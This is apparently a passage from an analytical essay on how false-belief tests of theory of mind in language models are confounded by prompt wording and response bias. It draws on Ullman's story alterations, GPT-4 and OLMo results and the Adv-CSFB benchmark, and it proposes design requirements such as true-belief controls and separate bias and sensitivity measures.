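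If a model is judged by how closely its answers match people's, the verb effect counts slightly in its favour, because people show it too. But a model can match people's answers on average and still differ greatly from them on individual passages. The best of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in people's answers across passages.

It is harder to tell whether a model uses the same computation as people. Sahin and colleagues note that brain-imaging studies have found a region in people that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, whereas in Qwen2.5-14B largely the same attention heads handled both. This may be a real difference, but knowing where a computation happens doesn't reveal how it works. The heads' signals also weren't fully interchangeable, since on the code tasks a direction taken from belief stories had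 only 36 percent of the effect of one taken from code.

Another approach is to fit several theories of decision-making to a long series of choices and see which predicts them best. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. People's choices best fitted a theory in which players anticipate how their own moves will influence the opponent. This method reveals more than a score does, but it can only identify the best of the theories that the researchers included.

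### Does inconsistency rule out belief attribution?

The argument from inconsistency goes like this:

1. A system that attributes beliefs gives the same answer in every format.
2. Language models give different answers in different formats.
3. So language models don't attribute beliefs.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) come close to asserting the first premise in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's cues. They argue that a model with robust theory of mind should answer correctly however researchers obtain the answer, and that a model that fails even one task doesn't have theory of mind in general.

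Each of the 613 readers in the human study saw only one ending, so we can't tell which of them would have answered differently with another. But if the endings were assigned at random, the difference between the groups means that some would have. It would be absurd to conclude that those readers don't attribute beliefs, so a similar change in a model's answers isn't enough to show that the model doesn't.

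A defender could reply that people's inconsistency is minor, and weaken the premise to say that what the character saw should matter more than the verb. People meet this standard. Their accuracy of 82.7 percent implies that seeing the move changed their rate of Start answers by about 65 percentage points, while the verb can have changed it by at most about 25. OLMo 2 32B also meets it, because the verb changed its rate by 27 points and what the character saw changed it by 33 or 58, depending on the ending. OLMo 2 13B doesn't, because the verb changed its rate by 55 points and what the character saw changed it by 13 or 44. The weaker premise therefore supports conclusions about particular models, but not about language models in general.

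The first premise also leaves out the other abilities that each format requires. Predicting an action requires attributing a desire as well as a belief, and choosing a lettered option requires matching the answer to an option. A system could attribute the right belief every time and still fail at one of these steps. Jones and colleagues point out that even people's scores on one theory-of-mind test don't necessarily correlate with their scores on another. Shapira and colleagues are more optimistic about the human tests, but both groups warn against treating a model's success on one of them as proof that it has theory of mind.

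One reply is to compare tasks that need the same reasoning. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) does this with two settings. In one, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he likes or dislikes apples and oranges. In the other, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about their genres. Every situation in one setting has a counterpart in the other. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

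But the settings aren't quite equivalent. If the box contains both fruits, Jason can take an apple and leave the oranges. A visitor who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance, so it might be worth waiting for a pure action film. Waiting another 85 minutes isn't obviously comparable to walking 50 steps, either. So a person might reasonably make different predictions in the two settings.

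Muchovej and colleagues have a better test, which stays within one setting. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that walk when told that he dislikes apples. Its predictions and inferences often didn't match. This is good evidence that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o didn't use a single consistent theory. It doesn't show that the model never attributed a belief, unless attributing a belief requires such a theory by definition.

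### Small alterations

A 2023 debate concerned a similar inference from failure. Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false belief tasks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed details of two of the stories so that the character no longer had a reason to be mistaken. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out.

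The direct endings were "She believes that the bag is full of ..." and "John thinks that the cat is in the ...". The indirect ones were "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating ..." and "John will look for the cat in the ...". The table shows the probability, in percent, that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer:

| Alteration | Direct ending | Indirect ending |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
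| Sam can't read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87 | 63 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97 | 74 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply.

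In all eight stories, the wrong answer was more probable after the direct ending than after the indirect one, although Ullman didn't focus on this comparison. The stories act as unusual true-belief controls, so we would expect this result if "thinks" and "believes" hint at a mistake. The stories about the cat are especially relevant because "will look for" avoids the possible hint in "goes to get". But each comparison comes from one story given to one model, and some of the differences are tiny. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to meaningless changes. In the story with the transparent bag, one extra space before a sentence made "chocolate" more probable than "popcorn" after the indirect ending.

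Whether these failures are evidence about theory of mind depends on what else the alterations require of the model. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) added one missing inference at a time to stories in which Anna finds a transparent container with a misleading label. Without these additions, GPT-4 was right 20 percent of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, while adding that Anna looked at the container raised accuracy to 40 percent. Accuracy was 90 percent when the added sentence stated that she recognised what was inside, but 27 percent when it stated that she recognised what the label said, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the improvement.

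GPT-4 could therefore use Anna's knowledge once the story supplied it. It had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it. The ordinary false belief task also starts with working out what people know from what they can see. Pi and colleagues call this a common-sense inference, which makes the failure sound unrelated to theory of mind, but the experiment only identifies the step that failed. It doesn't show that the step lies outside the ability being tested.

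Later models do much better on most of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of these alterations. On the eight questions about labels and signs, the four reasoning models scored between 6.5 and 8 points. All four also answered correctly when one character had phoned the other. But in a story about Adu's flower, none scored a point when the flower was on top of the suitcase instead of inside it, and only GPT-5 got even half marks when the containers were transparent.

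Those remaining failures are less clear-cut than the scores make them seem. The expected answer assumes that Adu sees the flower as soon as he enters the room. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around, but the new version leaves this out and says only that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. The prompt "Adu will look for the flower on the ..." also suggests that he hasn't spotted it yet. People might hesitate too, and Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still better than the models.

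### Are indirect prompts purer?

The case for preferring indirect prompts has two premises:

1. A prompt that names the mental state influences the answer independently of what the character saw.
2. A prompt about behaviour doesn't.

If both were true, the behavioural prompt would be the better measure of belief attribution. The evidence for the first is good, but how much the first matters is debatable. If a hint shifts every answer by the same amount, researchers can measure the shift with true-belief controls and correct for it. This correction fails only if the hint pushes nearly all answers to one side or also weakens the effect of what the character saw.

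The second premise is weaker. "Goes to get" may hint that the object is really there, and OLMo 2 7B named the real location in 94 of 96 passages with that ending. "She loves eating ..." requires even more reasoning, because the model has to combine Sam's belief about the bag with her delight to infer which food she likes. A wrong answer could come from a mistake about the belief, the desire or the link between them.

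A more neutral ending, such as "walks over to the ...", would make an indirect prompt less biased, but the model would still have to infer an action from a belief and a desire.

Indirect prompts can still be the right choice. Yan and colleagues note that developmental psychologists assess theory of mind by how it affects behaviour as well as by what people say. Someone who wants to know whether a model will anticipate a user's mistake should test that behaviour itself. Such a test is more relevant to the purpose, but it doesn't isolate belief attribution, because it also measures everything else needed to act on the belief.

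### Children's questions and infants' eyes

Developmental psychologists have had a similar dispute about children. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which young children who would otherwise fail showed some ability when researchers reduced the task's other demands. Changing only the verb doesn't seem to be enough, since Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between "look" and "think" questions.

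Tests of spontaneous looking remove the question altogether. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005), Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed infants an actor who had or hadn't seen a toy move. The infants looked longer when the actor reached for a place that didn't match her belief. If they did so because the reach surprised them, children attribute false beliefs years before they can answer Maxi's question.

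Other looking tests record where people look before the character acts, and these have been hard to replicate. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (2018), Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four of them with the original materials. Only one replicated reliably, and it failed to replicate once the researchers removed confounds. Results from the different tests also didn't correlate. These findings don't refute the 2005 experiment, which used a different measure, but they do show that removing the question doesn't guarantee a purer test of theory of mind, because looking can have other causes.

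The parallel with language models fails in several ways. An infant's gaze and a child's spoken answer may come from partly separate processes, so gaze could reveal knowledge that the spoken answer doesn't. A model's word probabilities are not separate from its answer in this way, because the model uses them to write the answer. A prompt that uses "goes to get" also differs from a looking-time measure, because the model still has to read a sentence.

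Children in the classic experiments also watch dolls act out the story, whereas a model learns everything from a narrator. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a narrator to mention only what matters. If a story stresses that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may suspect that the label will fool her. Wording makes up more of a model's evidence than a child's, so the small effect of wording on children is a poor guide to its effect on models.

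The test may also be difficult for models in different ways than it is for children. A three-year-old has to remember where the chocolate was, while a model has the whole story in its prompt and may have read many descriptions of the test. Ullman therefore sees no contradiction in trusting the test for children and doubting it for models.

### Does one success prove competence?

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, meaning what someone is able to do, from performance, meaning what they actually do on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may still make mistakes when tired. Applied to language models, the distinction suggests this argument:

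1. A system without the ability to attribute beliefs would fail in every format.
2. The model succeeds in at least one format.
3. Its failures in other formats come from demands unrelated to belief.

The conclusion is that the model has the competence and that its failures are only failures of performance. This is nearly the reverse of the argument from inconsistency, in which a single failure is decisive evidence against competence.

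The first premise is false if "succeeds" means a high score on false-belief stories, because a response bias can produce one. In the ParaphrasedToMi results reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 percent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77 and 59.5 percent. If every wrong answer named the other location, o1-preview treated characters as mistaken 36 points more often in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 36.5 points more often. The two models therefore distinguished the stories about equally well, and o1-preview's perfect score came mainly from a stronger tendency to treat characters as mistaken.

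Someone defending the argument could count a model as passing only if it succeeds on both kinds of story. This is reasonable, and a model that passed such a test on new stories would have shown some real sensitivity to what characters know. It still might not use the same computation as people, which matters to those who define theory of mind by that computation.

The third premise needs separate evidence for each failure. Pi and colleagues provided some by adding one inference at a time. De Haan and colleagues suggest more generally that models already had most of the necessary skills and that odd prompts disrupted their reasoning. Improvement after a helpful prompt is consistent with this view but doesn't establish it, because a prompt can raise scores for other reasons.

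In the game studied by Sohail and colleagues, for example, the researchers asked models to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Only GPT-4.1 both earned more and predicted better than chance. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped the other two models partly by making them less repetitive. Someone who saw only these two models' payoffs might have concluded that the prompt had revealed an existing ability to predict the opponent's moves.

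### What a sound test needs

A test of format effects should pair every ending with both false-belief stories and true-belief controls. It should also include several mental-state verbs, and at least one ending with neither a mental-state verb nor a hint about the object's location.

The results should keep bias and discrimination apart for each ending. Where a model's probabilities are available, researchers can calculate log-odds versions of both:

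bias = (log-odds in false-belief stories + log-odds in controls) / 2

sensitivity = log-odds in false-belief stories − log-odds in controls

In the invented example with Sean's book, changing "thinks" to "goes to get" moves the bias from +0.49 to about −1.59, while sensitivity stays at about 1.8. A zero bias means the model leans towards neither place on average.

People should answer the same prompts, because they might not get everything right. If each person answered several stories with different endings, the results would also show how consistent individuals are.

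Shapira and colleagues' Adv-CSFB benchmark, built from Ullman's alterations, shows what these requirements would change. In its stories about moved objects, the model completes both "Maria thinks that the bananas are in the ..." and "When Maria comes back, she will first look for the bananas in the ...", and Shapira and colleagues average the results. The last column below is based on the assumption that every wrong answer names the other place.

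| Story | GPT-4's accuracy | Old-place answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false belief | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% | 100% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 did not simply name the old place every time, because a model that did would have scored zero on the second and third rows as well as the last two. It responded strongly to the character being told and not at all to the character being able to see, a difference that an overall accuracy score would hide. The average for the question about the mover might also hide a large effect of the verb. A score of 68.8 percent could mean about 69 percent with both endings, or 100 percent with "will first look for" and about 38 percent with "thinks".

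Applied to these stories, the requirements would lead to the following changes:

| Requirement | Now | Change | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross endings with what the character saw | No version in which Maria simply watches the move | Add one for every story | Whether the 97.5% depends on her absence |
| Neutral ending | None | "Wanting a banana, Maria walks over to the ..." | Which of the existing endings shifts the answer |
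| Several mental verbs | "Thinks" only | Add "believes" and "is sure" | Whether the effect is specific to "thinks" |
| Bias and discrimination for each ending | One average accuracy | Report both, ending by ending | Whether a low score comes from a habit or from missing what Maria knows |
| People on identical prompts | None | Test readers on every version | Whether the "trivial" alterations are trivial for people |

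The most urgent addition is a plain control in which Maria watches the move. The transparent containers already give her a true belief, but the model must also infer that she can see inside them. If a model succeeded on the plain control and failed with the transparent containers, the problem would be that inference, not a general tendency to treat her as mistaken.

The benchmark's wording also needs checking. Hu and colleagues found that one of its stories describes a hard drive whose label "confusingly" says that the drive contains video files when it contains audio. That word leads the reader to expect a mistake before any question appears. If the matching control used the same word, the word's influence would show up as bias, and researchers could remove the word and test the model again.
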